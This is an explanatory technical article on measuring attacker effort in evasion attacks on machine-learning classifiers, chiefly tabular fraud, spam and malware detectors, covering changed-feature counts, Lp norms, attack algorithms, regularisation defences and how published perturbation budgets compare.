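# Attacker effort in adversarial machine learning: counting changed features and measuring the size of changes

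## Evasion attacks and the quantities called effort

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Much of the field concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email and "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for a payment. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters an input so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The best-known examples are images with changes too slight for a person to see, but banks, lenders and network operators mostly run their classifiers on tables, in which each row is a record and each column is a feature, such as an amount or a device type.

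Researchers who study evasion attacks need to measure how hard an attack is and how easily somebody would notice it. For both, they usually use the number of features the attacker changed and the size of the changes. These measures are convenient because a researcher can compute them from two rows of a table, without knowing anything about prices or who checks the records. They are open to doubt for the same reason, since prices and checks can affect how hard an attack is and whether anyone notices it.

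### Feature space and problem space

Suppose a fraudster uses stolen card details to pay $200 in an online shop. The bank's classifier receives only four values: the amount, the device type (an Android phone), the email domain and the card type (debit). Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) introduce *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* with a two-feature version of this payment. In their experiments on about 600,000 transactions, the attacker can change the device type, the email domain and the card type.

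The four values form a vector x = (x1, ..., xd), with d = 4. The feature space is the set of vectors that the classifier reads. The problem space is the set of real objects that these vectors describe, such as payments, web pages, network traffic and programs. An attacker has to act in the problem space, but most of the mathematics of attacks is done in the feature space. The two spaces do not correspond exactly.

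Some vectors correspond to no real object. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) describe a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible on a real page. Different objects can also share a vector. A record with "iPhone" in the device column looks the same whether the fraudster bought an iPhone or ran software that imitates one. Changing one property of a real object may also change others. A card of a different type, for example, may come from a different bank and have no payment history, which changes those columns too if the classifier uses them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call these side-effect features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, as part of a formal account of when an attack in the problem space exists.

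Attacks that modify real objects directly avoid the mismatch, but Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no technique that does this across domains. Researchers have to build a separate attack for each domain, such as malware, PDF files or phishing pages. Most general-purpose studies therefore modify feature vectors instead.

### The perturbation and its norms

The perturbation is the difference δ = x' − x between the altered vector x' and the original x. To compute it for the payment, the categories need numbers. Let Android be 0 and iPhone 1, let debit be 0 and credit 1, and let the email provider be its position on a list that starts at 0. The original payment is x = (200, 0, 0, 0). The fraudster now lowers the amount to $198, makes the phone look like an iPhone and registers an address with provider number 2. The altered vector is x' = (198, 1, 2, 0), so δ = (−2, 1, 2, 0). Four formulas turn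 this into a single number:

- L0 = the number of entries of δ that are not zero. Here it is 3.
- L1 = |δ1| + ... + |δd|. Here it is 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5.
- L2 = √(δ1² + ... + δd²). Here it is √(4 + 1 + 4 + 0) = 3.
- L∞ = the largest of |δ1|, ..., |δd|. Here it is 2.

L0 counts the changed features. Strictly, it is not a norm, since doubling every entry of δ leaves it unchanged, but researchers call it one. The other three measure magnitude, and their values are meaningful only with a stated scaling. If the bank records amounts in cents, the first entry becomes −200 and L∞ jumps from 2 to 200. If the bank numbers the email providers in a different order, the new provider might be number 7, and L1 rises from 5 to 10 although the fraudster has done nothing different. L0 stays at 3 in both cases.

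### Why an attack needs a limit

With no limit on δ, the attacker can submit any record, so evasion is trivial against any classifier that doesn't reject everything. The fraudster could change the $200 payment into a $3 coffee bought on their own card. Nobody could learn anything from the success rate of such attacks.

Studies therefore bound the perturbation or put a price on it. Ben-Tov and colleagues write the task in a form that fits many of them:

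find δ such that M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ ⊨ T, and Cost(δ) ≤ B.

The classifier M must return a label other than y, the altered record must satisfy the rules in T, and the cost must stay within the budget B. Some researchers fix B and count how many records the attacker can get past the classifier. Others look for the δ that works at the lowest cost. Kireev and colleagues add a profit-seeking attacker, who goes ahead only if the attacker utility (the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of making the change) reaches a chosen margin. In all these versions, the result depends on how Cost is defined, because an attack that changes few features can still require a lot of money.

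Assuming an unlimited attacker as a precaution makes the defender's classifier less accurate. If a fraudster can set the device type, email domain and card type at will, a classifier is safe only if it ignores all three. Kireev and colleagues trained such a classifier on their transaction data. It reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing.

### Four things under one word

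Authors tend to call whatever they limit "effort" or "cost". These words refer to at least four quantities, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

Enactment cost is the money, time or function the attacker gives up to make the changed object exist. Kireev and colleagues assign $0.10 to a change of device type, $0.20 to a new email domain and about $20 to a new card, with the card figure taken from darknet prices. On those figures, the perturbation (−2, 1, 2, 0) costs the fraudster 30 cents plus $2 of lost proceeds. Changing only the card type gives the perturbation (0, 0, 0, 1), which has the value 1 under all four formulas. It is smaller than the first perturbation by every norm but costs almost nine times as much.

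Search effort is the queries, data, computing and skill an attacker uses to find a change that works. An attacker can often use less of one by using more of another. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks that query the target as often as they need with attacks that query it once. Before making that one query, the attacker must have data that resemble the target's training data, train a substitute model on them and defeat the substitute. Unlike enactment cost, search effort need not be repeated for every attack. A fraudster who discovers that a certain email provider gets payments through can keep using it, at least until the bank retrains its classifier, but must pay another $20 for every new card.

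Inconspicuousness is how unlikely a specified observer is to flag the altered input. A cardholder reading a statement sees the amount but not the device type, while an automatic anomaly detector at the bank may have access to all four columns. For images, the obvious observer is a person looking at the picture, who can't see small enough pixel changes. Kireev and colleagues doubt that imperceptibility carries over to tables. They ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, which can't be answered without specifying the observer.

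A record is either feasible or not, depending on whether it satisfies the rules that any real record in the domain obeys. A payment of minus $5 is not feasible, and neither is a device type halfway between Android and iPhone. An attack that treats every feature as a continuous number can easily produce such a device type. Rules can also tie features together, as in Itzhakev and colleagues' example of body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. An attacker who alters only a patient's weight has changed one feature and made an impossible record. Correcting the index makes the record feasible again but raises the count to two, so minimising the count alone favours the impossible record.

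A feasible record can still look suspicious. For example, a $9,000 payment at four in the morning to a shop the cardholder has never used breaks no rule, but it may well prompt a call from the bank. A feasible record can also be impossible for a particular attacker to produce, because the attacker can influence only some of the features, called mutable features.

### How the literature files the same numbers

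Ben-Tov and colleagues try to keep two quantities low: the number of changed features and a version of L∞ that divides each change by the range of its feature. They call the pair a "proxy to the adversarial effort". They interpret the count as the variety of tasks the attacker faces and the scaled L∞ as the extent of work within each task. By keeping both low, they also hope to make the attack inconspicuous and limit its financial cost. However, they evaluate attacks only by the success rate, the rate of successes that also satisfy the rules, and the two quantities themselves. These metrics don't directly measure whether an observer would notice the attack or how much money it would cost.

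Itzhakev and colleagues treat the number of changed features and the size of the changes (measured by L2) as part of the attacker's risk, along with the success rate and the number of queries. They use "effort" only for the time, data and computing that an attack takes. Yet they justify including the number of changed features because it reflects the cost and feasibility of changing particular features, which has little to do with the risk of exposure. An attack that changes two features by a small amount, but needs 5,000 queries to find them, is low-effort by the measure in *CaFA*. Itzhakev and colleagues would call it low-risk for its small perturbation and high-risk for its queries, and its effort would depend on how long the computer ran and how much data the attacker needed.

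*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, separates these quantities more fully. It has separate headings for efficiency (time, memory and queries), feasibility, and plausibility, which is close to inconspicuousness. In its tally, 44 of the studies address feasibility, 18 address efficiency and 11 address plausibility. Enactment cost has no heading of its own but appears as a reason for treating some features as immutable, so the tally doesn't show how many of the studies considered it.

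### From prices to distances

The earliest work assigned an explicit effort to changing each feature. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that in spam, fraud and intrusion detection an adversary manipulates the data to evade the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, then wrote the attacker's total effort as a sum over features, a1·|δ1| + ... + ad·|δd|, where ai is the effort of moving feature i by one unit, and tested their methods on spam filters. (If every ai is 1, the sum is the L1 norm.) They treated learning how the classifier works as a separate problem, because they thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker already knows. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers "largely abandoned" the per-feature approach after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small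 for people to see could alter a neural network's answer. Distances suited images because all pixels share one scale and a picture at a small distance from the original looks the same to a person. When researchers began to study attacks on tables as a separate subject, at the end of the 2010s, they mostly started from the image methods. Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogue 19 gradient-based attacks, which use the model's derivatives to choose the changes, and 13 of these adapt an attack on images. Of the 53 studies, 34 use one of the L norms as an attack objective.

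## Counting changed features

The count is the easiest of the four formulas to apply to a table because it only requires checking whether two values are equal, which works for both dollar amounts and device types. Itzhakev and colleagues consider L2 and L∞ meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a scale, and payment records meet neither condition.

The argument for measuring effort by the number of changed features is that each field of a record tends to require a different task to change. A fraudster changes the email domain by registering an account, the device type by running software that imitates another phone, and the card type by buying another card. A fraudster who needs only one of these changes has only one task to learn and carry out. Kireev and colleagues accordingly call it realistic to assume that changing more features costs the attacker more, although they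 also let the cost differ between features. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) make a similar argument about programs in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They tested their attack on images, but expected that changing few features would make attacks with malware much easier, because an executable file is harder to alter than a picture.

Changing fewer fields should also break fewer relations between them. A record with d fields contains d(d − 1)/2 pairs of fields, and changing k fields affects k(2d − k − 1)/2 of those pairs. With 20 fields, two changes affect 37 of the 190 pairs and five changes affect 85. These figures are upper limits on the number of broken relations, since many pairs in a real table have no rule connecting them. The argument also depends on the attacker needing no extra changes to repair a relation, which the body mass index example showed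 is not always the case.

### What counts as one change

Many classifiers accept only numerical input, so the bank has to turn the device column into numbers. One common method is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With three device types, Android becomes (1, 0, 0) and iPhone becomes (0, 1, 0). Switching from one to the other changes two columns, although the fraudster has changed only the device type. The altered payment in the previous section had a count of three (amount, device type and email provider). With one-hot columns for the device and the provider, its count is five.

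An attack that minimises the number of altered columns will therefore tend to change numbers rather than categories, only because of the encoding. It may also turn off the Android column without turning on another, which counts as one change instead of two but describes a payment made from no device. Counting the fields as they were before encoding fixes this. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) minimise a count in which each column can have its own weight. Giving every one-hot column a weight of one half makes a switch of category count as one change. They also show how to require that exactly one column in each group equals 1.

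Side effects raise a different problem. If a newly bought card changes the card type, the issuing bank and the country, the count could be one or three. Which number is right depends on what the count is supposed to measure. For the attacker's work, the sensible count is one, with the bank and the country treated as side effects. For the chance that somebody notices, all three fields matter, since a fraud analyst may well spot the foreign bank. (The two numbers can lie much further apart in network traffic, where many columns derive from the same packets.)

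Changing one field can also take many actions. Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, uses features that record whether a particular string, such as a permission or a network address, occurs in an app. If the app contacts an address from twenty places in its code, the attacker has to edit all twenty to change one feature from 1 to 0. To raise the field "earlier purchases" from 0 to 10, a fraudster has to make ten purchases. No change of encoding solves this, because the count reflects only whether each field differs.

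The most workable convention is to count each changed field of the original record as one change and to list side effects and repeated actions separately. This count is easy to reproduce, but it equals the number of actions the attacker took only when each action changes one field.

### Finding the smallest count for a linear score

An attacker who wants to change as few features as possible has to choose which ones. With d features there are 2^d possible sets, so trying them all is impractical for a detector with thousands of features. For a linear classifier, however, the attacker can sort the features by how far changing each one can move the score toward the other class, then change them in that order until the classification flips.

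A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w1·x1 + ... + wd·xd + b, where each weight wi gives the effect of feature i. Suppose the bank blocks a payment if the score is zero or higher, and the $200 payment scores 1.6. For every feature, the attacker works out the largest drop in the score that changing this feature alone can produce. For a number, the drop is the weight times the attainable change. For a category, it is the weight of the current category minus the lowest weight among the available ones. Suppose also that the fraudster is willing to lower the amount by at most $50. With invented weights and b = −2, the four features look like this:

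| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest attainable contribution | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Card type | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Amount (0.01 per dollar) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Device type | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The attacker changes features one at a time, starting with the one that can lower the score most, until the score is below zero. Changing the email provider lowers the score from 1.6 to 0.5, and changing the card type then lowers it to −0.2, so the attacker must change at least two features.

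No other method can do better. In a linear score the drops add up, so changing k features lowers the score by at most the sum of their drops, and that sum is largest for the k features at the top of the list. If changing those k features doesn't get the payment through, changing any other k won't either.

Sorting features by weight alone would give the wrong order. The amount has a weight of only 0.01 per dollar, but reducing it by $50 lowers the score more than changing the device does. Weights are enough when all features are binary, as in Drebin, because every possible change has size 1. The attacker only has to exclude changes that would stop the malware from working.

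The proof also requires that the attacker can combine changes freely. If the new card comes from a foreign bank, and this adds 0.5 to the score, buying the card lowers the score by only 0.2 and moves from second place to last in the sorted list. The attacker can still sort whole acts by their net effect if each act alters different fields. If acts overlap or rules tie fields together, sorting may not give the smallest count.

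The attacker must also know the weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) simulated attackers of Drebin with different levels of knowledge, who ranked changes by their own estimates of the weights. They note that attackers with better estimates can evade the detector with fewer changes. A count measured with a poorly informed attacker is therefore higher than the true minimum, and an attacker can often lower it by searching harder.

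### Neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the drops don't add up. Papernot and colleagues deal with this by choosing a few features at a time and recalculating after every choice. Their attack pushes an input towards a target class t. For each feature i they compute two derivatives:

- ai = how fast the network's output for class t rises when feature i increases.
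- ri = how fast the outputs for all other classes, added together, rise when feature i increases.

A useful feature has a positive ai and a negative ri, and its score is ai·|ri|. All other features score zero. The list of scores is called a saliency map.

Very few single features meet both conditions, so the attack selects pairs and adds up their derivatives. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a = 5 and r = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and r = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and r = −5.9, which makes them a very good pair. The attack changes both pixels, recomputes the derivatives and looks for the next pair.

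Papernot and colleagues tested the method on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, allowing it to change at most 14.5% of the pixels. They tried to get each of 30,000 images classified as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32.

The average of 32 changed pixels may be higher than necessary, because the attack never reverses a choice and so can miss a smaller set that would work. It also selects pixels using derivatives, which describe the effect of a tiny change, but then moves each selected pixel to its maximum value. Papernot and colleagues chose this large step after finding that smaller steps increased the number of pixels they had to change.

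### Tree ensembles

Saliency maps don't work on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees to get a score. Each tree applies tests to a record, such as whether the amount is below $100, until the record reaches a leaf that holds a number. The score stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the derivatives that saliency maps rely on are zero almost everywhere.

Kantchelian and colleagues make use of these flat stretches. All values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same result, so the search only has to consider a finite number of intervals for each feature. They write it as an integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. There is an unknown for every test (1 if the altered record passes it, 0 if not) and for every leaf (1 if the record ends there). The solution must satisfy these conditions:

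- Tests on the same feature agree with each other. An amount below $100 is also below $200.
- The record ends in exactly one leaf of each tree, and that leaf fits the results of the tests.
- The leaf values add up to a score on the other side of the decision threshold.

The solver looks for the solution with the fewest features outside their original interval. The same program can minimise L1, L2 or L∞ if the researcher changes the objective.

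*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) describes this as the strongest attack available to an attacker who knows the whole model. If the solver reports that no solution exists, no change to that record evades the classifier. A greedy search can't show this, because it may fail where a different choice of features would have succeeded.

The drawback is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known method is fast in every case. The solver worked on the ordinary models they tried. For larger problems, they developed a fast approximation that changes the most effective feature, then the next, until the label flips.

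Kantchelian and colleagues used these methods to compare how well seven types of model tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. Boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of the test images and random forests only 0.20%, about as few as any other model. But these two were the easiest to evade, both by the number of changed features and by each of the three norms.

### From spam filters to current attacks

Researchers have also used the count to evaluate classifiers. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli defined the "hardness of evasion" as the expected minimum number of features that an attacker has to change. Suppose four spam messages need 1, 2, 2 and 7 changes to get past a filter. The hardness of evasion is then the average, 3, although three of the four messages need at most two changes. A few hard cases can raise the average even when most cases are easy.

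A failed attack has no minimum count, so anyone calculating an average must also decide how to treat failures. Papernot and colleagues therefore report an average of 4.02% for successful attacks only and 4.44% for all attacks, including the failures, which had used up the whole allowance.

Lowd and Meek studied "good word" attacks, in which a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate email. They measured how many words a spammer had to add before a blocked message got through. If the filter's features record which words occur in a message, each new word is one changed feature. But a spammer can paste in fifty words almost as easily as five, so changing each feature doesn't take separate work. The number of added words is therefore better evidence of the filter's resistance than of the spammer's effort.

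Demontis and colleagues plotted the share of malware that a detector still catches as the attacker changes more features, rather than reporting an average. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps, and they limited the number of changes so that the altered malware would carry few traces of manipulation. Under the simulated attacks, Sec-SVM, a linear classifier they designed to resist evasion, did better than Drebin's ordinary linear classifier and earlier classifiers designed for security. The comparison is sound as a measure of robustness because Sec-SVM and Drebin's classifier read the same features. But an attacker who can add harmless strings to an app automatically may need hardly any extra work to make more changes.

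A classifier that spreads its weight over many features generally forces an attacker to change more of them, because no single change lowers the score by much. By contrast, Kantchelian and colleagues found that small changes to the heavily weighted pixels were enough to alter the output of one of their linear models, which a training penalty had pushed to rely on few pixels.

It is hard to say exactly how common the count is now. In addition to the 34 studies that use an L norm as an attack objective, Dyrmishi and colleagues found 12 that report one when evaluating their results. That makes 46 of 53, but the review doesn't separate the count from the other norms. Its descriptions of individual attacks suggest that the count is well established:

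- Two attacks adapt the saliency method of Papernot and colleagues to tables.
- Sheatsley and colleagues minimise the number of changed features while repairing broken rules.
- Ben-Tov and colleagues put a limit on the count.
- Nandy and colleagues include the number of edits in the quantity they minimise.
- Pandey and colleagues train a network to pick a minimal set of vulnerable features, and then attack only those.

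In their overview of earlier attacks on tabular data, Itzhakev and colleagues list two, one by Mathov and colleagues and one by Grolman and colleagues, whose only evaluation metrics were the success rate and the number of changed features.

### A single feature without a limit

The main objection to counting changed features is that the count doesn't limit how far any one feature can move. In the payment example, the smallest count was two because the fraudster would lower the amount by no more than $50. Without this condition, the fraudster can cut the payment from $200 to $39, which lowers the score by 1.61, to just below zero, with a count of one. This attack ranks as better because it changes fewer features, even though the fraudster gives up $161.

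The same is true of the worked example in Kantchelian and colleagues' paper, which consists of one tree and a record with the values 0 and 3. Raising the first value to 1, 2 or 2 million changes the label. All three solutions change one feature, so minimising the count does not favour the smallest change.

Defenders can also misjudge a model's robustness if they only count changed features. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on images in which an attack had altered up to 28 pixels by any amount. The new model was at least as accurate as the original, and an attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model in the comparison. But it was easier than the original to evade with small perturbations, as measured by L1, L2 and L∞.

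When every feature is binary, counting the changed features also measures the size of the change. Each change has size 1, so L1 equals the count and L2 is its square root. For Drebin, whose features are all binary, the attack with the fewest changes is therefore also the smallest by both norms. Categorical features are harder to measure, because the count treats all switches alike and there is no obvious distance between categories. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This is a single change, but it makes the applicant a much worse risk, and a lender would be right to refuse the loan.

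The usual response is to cap how much each feature can change. The attacker then looks for the δ with the fewest non-zero entries that gets the desired answer from the classifier and satisfies |δi| ≤ ci for every numeric feature i. The $50 limit on the payment was such a cap. For a categorical feature, a cap can only allow or forbid a change of category.

The smallest count depends heavily on the caps. For this payment it is one if the cap on changes to the amount is $161 or more, and two if the cap is $50. A published count is hard to interpret without its caps. Many studies keep each feature between the lowest and highest values in the data, which Dyrmishi and colleagues class with the basic rules on valid types and formats. This excludes a payment of minus $5 but allows a cut from $200 to $39 if other customers make $39 payments. A cap that prevents this cut has to depend on the original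 value, and whoever sets it must decide how large a change in dollars is comparable to a given change in any other numeric feature.

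## Measuring the size of the changes

A $50 cap on cuts to the amount allows a $1 cut and a $49 cut equally. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms give the larger cut a higher value, because all three increase with the size of the change when only one feature changes. They combine changes to several features differently, however, so minimising one norm often produces a different attack from minimising another.

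Suppose a linear score has weights (4, 2, 2, 1), and the attacker must lower it by 3 to reach the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. All four features are numeric and, for now, share a scale.

- Under L1, a unit of movement costs the same in every feature. The attacker puts all of it into the first feature, which lowers the score by 4 per unit, and needs 3/4 = 0.75 units.
- Under L2, the cost of a movement depends on its square, so the end of a long movement costs more than the start of a new one. The attacker moves all four features in proportion to their weights, and the total length is 0.6.
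- Under L∞, only the largest movement counts. Once one feature has moved, the others can move just as far at no extra cost. Moving all four by t lowers the score by 9t, so t = 1/3.

| The attacker minimises | Perturbation | Count | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.75, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L2 | (−0.48, −0.24, −0.24, −0.12) | 4 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| L∞ | (−0.33, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33) | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
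| Count, with a cap of 0.5 per feature | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With the cap in the last row, the first feature can lower the score by only 2, so the attacker needs a second one.

Minimising L1 tends to produce attacks that change few features, but L1 can't replace a count of the changed features. Under the cap, (−0.5, −0.25, −0.25, 0) also lowers the score by 3 and has the same L1 as the attack in the last row, but it changes three features instead of two.

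### The distance to a linear boundary

The three results all depend on the largest drop in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce, which is called the dual norm of the weights and written ‖w‖*. When size is measured by the L1 norm, the best perturbation changes only the feature with the largest |wi|, so the dual norm is that value, here 4. Under the L∞ norm, every feature can move by a full unit, so the dual norm is the sum of all |wi|, here 9. Under the L2 norm, the best perturbation points in the opposite direction to the weight vector, and the dual norm is the L2 norm of the weights, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5.

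Because the score is linear, a perturbation of size r can lower it by at most r·‖w‖*. To lower it by m, the attacker needs r·‖w‖* ≥ m. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has the size

distance = m / ‖w‖*,

where m is the margin, the gap between the record's score and the threshold. With m = 3 this gives 3/4, 3/5 and 3/9, as before. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the rule for the whole family of Lp norms, to which L1, L2 and L∞ belong. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives the perturbation itself, using a result that Melachrinoudis published in 1997: each feature moves in proportion to |wi| raised to the power q − 1. For L2 that power is 1, so the movements follow the weights. For L∞ it is 0, so all the movements are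 equal.

The distance assumes an attacker who knows the weights. Franceschi and colleagues compared it with random noise and found that, for typical weights, noise has to be larger by a factor that grows like √d, where d is the number of features, to have a given chance of changing the answer. The square root is 28 for an image with 784 pixels but only about 4.5 for a table with 20 columns, so knowing the weights should reduce the perturbation an attacker needs much less in a small table than in an image.

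### From linear scores to neural networks

The rule also works approximately for a neural network whose boundary is nearly flat around the record. The gradient, the list of derivatives of the network's score, replaces the weights. Several standard attacks rely on this approximation.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. This is the L∞ solution from the worked example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the record back whenever it moves further than ε from the original. DeepFool, which needs no ε, replaces the curved boundary with a flat one, takes the shortest L2 step towards it, and repeats this until the model's answer changes.

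FGSM and PGD show whether an attack succeeds within a given budget, while DeepFool estimates how large a budget the attacker needs. Neither gives an exact minimum when the decision boundary is curved. Like saliency maps, these three attacks don't work directly on tree ensembles.

### What the norm implies for defence

A defender can increase the distance to the boundary by keeping ‖w‖* small without reducing the margins. Which weights count as small depends on the norm the attacker is trying to minimise. Compare the weights (4, 2, 2, 1) with (5, 0, 0, 0), again for a record whose score must fall by 3:

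| Weights | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first classifier is more robust under L1, the second is more robust under L∞, and the two are equally robust under L2. Two studies that each report only one norm can therefore rank the same defences in opposite orders.

Many linear classifiers are trained with a regulariser, which is a penalty on the size of the weights. The standard example is the support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the errors on the training data plus c·‖w‖. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that this penalty is equivalent to a defence against an adversary who disturbs the training records. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, a defender gets the same classifier by dropping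 the penalty and minimising the errors under the worst possible disturbances whose sizes, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c. The proof relies on some record always being on the wrong side of the boundary. A disturbance of size c to that record can raise the training error by exactly c·‖w‖, and dividing the disturbance among several records cannot raise it further.

The regulariser therefore has to be the dual of the norm the defender expects the attacker to minimise. Penalising the largest absolute weight protects against L1 attacks, and penalising the sum of the absolute weights protects against L∞ attacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) restates an older result that, for data a linear classifier can separate, the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest weights in the dual norm.

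The theorem of Xu and colleagues is more useful for choosing a regulariser than for guaranteeing safety. Its budget c limits the total change across all training records, but a fraudster can alter every fraudulent payment. If each of 1,000 records could change by c, the total would be 1,000c. Xu and colleagues consider protection against changes that large too conservative.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested the pairing on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). The spam filter used 200 features that recorded whether a word was present. The PDF detector used 114 keyword counts, which the simulated attacker could only increase, because removing keywords might break the file. The researchers trained SVMs with five different regularisers, then let the attacker change more and more features. The SVM with a penalty on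 its largest weight lost the least accuracy, as the theory predicts for attackers who concentrate on a few features.

The ‖w‖∞ penalty makes the weights nearly equal, so hardly any of them are zero and the classifier has to compute every feature, which is a drawback on a phone. Demontis, Russu and colleagues therefore proposed the mixed penalty (1 − ρ)·‖w‖1 + ρ·‖w‖∞, in which a lower ρ produces more zero weights and less security. The experiments were small. Each of the five runs used 500 training files and 500 test files, drawn at random.

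### Choosing a scale

In a real table, the features don't share a scale. An L∞ budget of 1 in raw units lets the attacker change an income by one dollar, an age by one year and a yes/no field from one extreme to the other. Researchers therefore usually divide each change by some number si that is typical of the feature. This amounts to setting prices. In the effort formula of Lowd and Meek, dividing by si is the same as choosing ai = 1/si. (Some attacks weight features by their importance to the classifier instead.)

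The choice of si can change which feature the attacker should move. Suppose that the first three features in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1 and the fourth has a standard deviation of 10. When the features are measured in standard deviations, the weights become (4, 2, 2, 10). The smallest L1 attack now moves the fourth feature by 0.3 standard deviations instead of moving the first, even though the classifier and the record are the same.

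Take an invented income feature that runs from $0 to $1,000,000 and has a standard deviation of $50,000. An L∞ budget of ε = 0.1 allows very different changes depending on the scale:

| Scale | Change that ε = 0.1 allows |
|---|---|
| Raw dollars | $0.10 |
| Divided by the range | $100,000 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | $5,000 |
| Quantiles | Moving past 10% of customers |

A smaller ε can allow a larger change. A budget of 1/30 of the range (about 0.033) lets the attacker change the income by about $33,333, nearly seven times the $5,000 allowed by a budget of 0.1 standard deviations.

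Dividing by the range puts all features between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 always means a tenth of the way from the lowest value to the highest. But the range depends on only two records, those with the lowest and highest values. If a new customer with an income of $2,000,000 doubles the range in a table of 100,000 customers, the change that the attacker may make to every other income also doubles, while the standard deviation rises by less than 1%.

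Dividing by the standard deviation makes the budget depend on how much customers typically differ. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, use this scale in a measure they call sensitivity, which adds up the changes to the numeric features after dividing each change by that feature's standard deviation. They do this because a given change has more impact on a feature whose values lie close together. The scale also affects defence, since Xu and colleagues point out that giving all features roughly the same variance before training amounts to assuming that the disturbances are larger in some raw features than in others. A defender who standardises a table and then trains an ordinary SVM has in effect assumed that an attacker can move every feature the same number of standard deviations.

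Standard deviations still measure changes to skewed features poorly, because $5,000 is a big difference between two low incomes and a trivial one between two high incomes. Quantiles account for this by replacing each value with the share of customers below it. If 10% of customers earn between $30,000 and $35,000, moving from one end of that band to the other has a size of 0.1. But if only one customer in 10,000 earns between $500,000 and $900,000, raising an income from $500,000 to $900,000 has a size of just 0.0001. Quantiles also need a rule for ties. In a column where 90% of the values are zero, a change from 0 to 1 could have a size of almost nothing or of 0.9, depending on where the rule places the zeros.

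### Why published budgets are hard to compare

Recent studies use different norms, scales and values of ε. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) attacks a credit-default model under L∞ with ε = 0.05 on standardised features. In the income example, this would allow a change of $2,500. FGSM lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks risky customers above safe ones, from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar describes the budget as consistent with earlier work on tabular data and cites Kantchelian and colleagues, but they compared models on images of handwritten digits.

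He, Ouyang and colleagues also use L∞, and set ε to 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. For the income feature, 0.3 would mean a change of $15,000 if ε is measured in standard deviations, or $300,000 if it is measured as a share of the range. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, because equal changes can take different amounts of effort when features have different ranges.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses L2 with ε = 0.5 for four datasets that range from 28 to 756 features. Even if the features had the same scale as Baviskar's, how the two budgets compare would depend on the number of features. Moving all d features by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 0.05·√d. For the phishing data, with 63 features, this is 0.40, so every attack within Baviskar's budget would also be within the L2 budget. For the botnet data, with 756 features, it is 1.37, so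 many attacks within Baviskar's budget would exceed the L2 budget.

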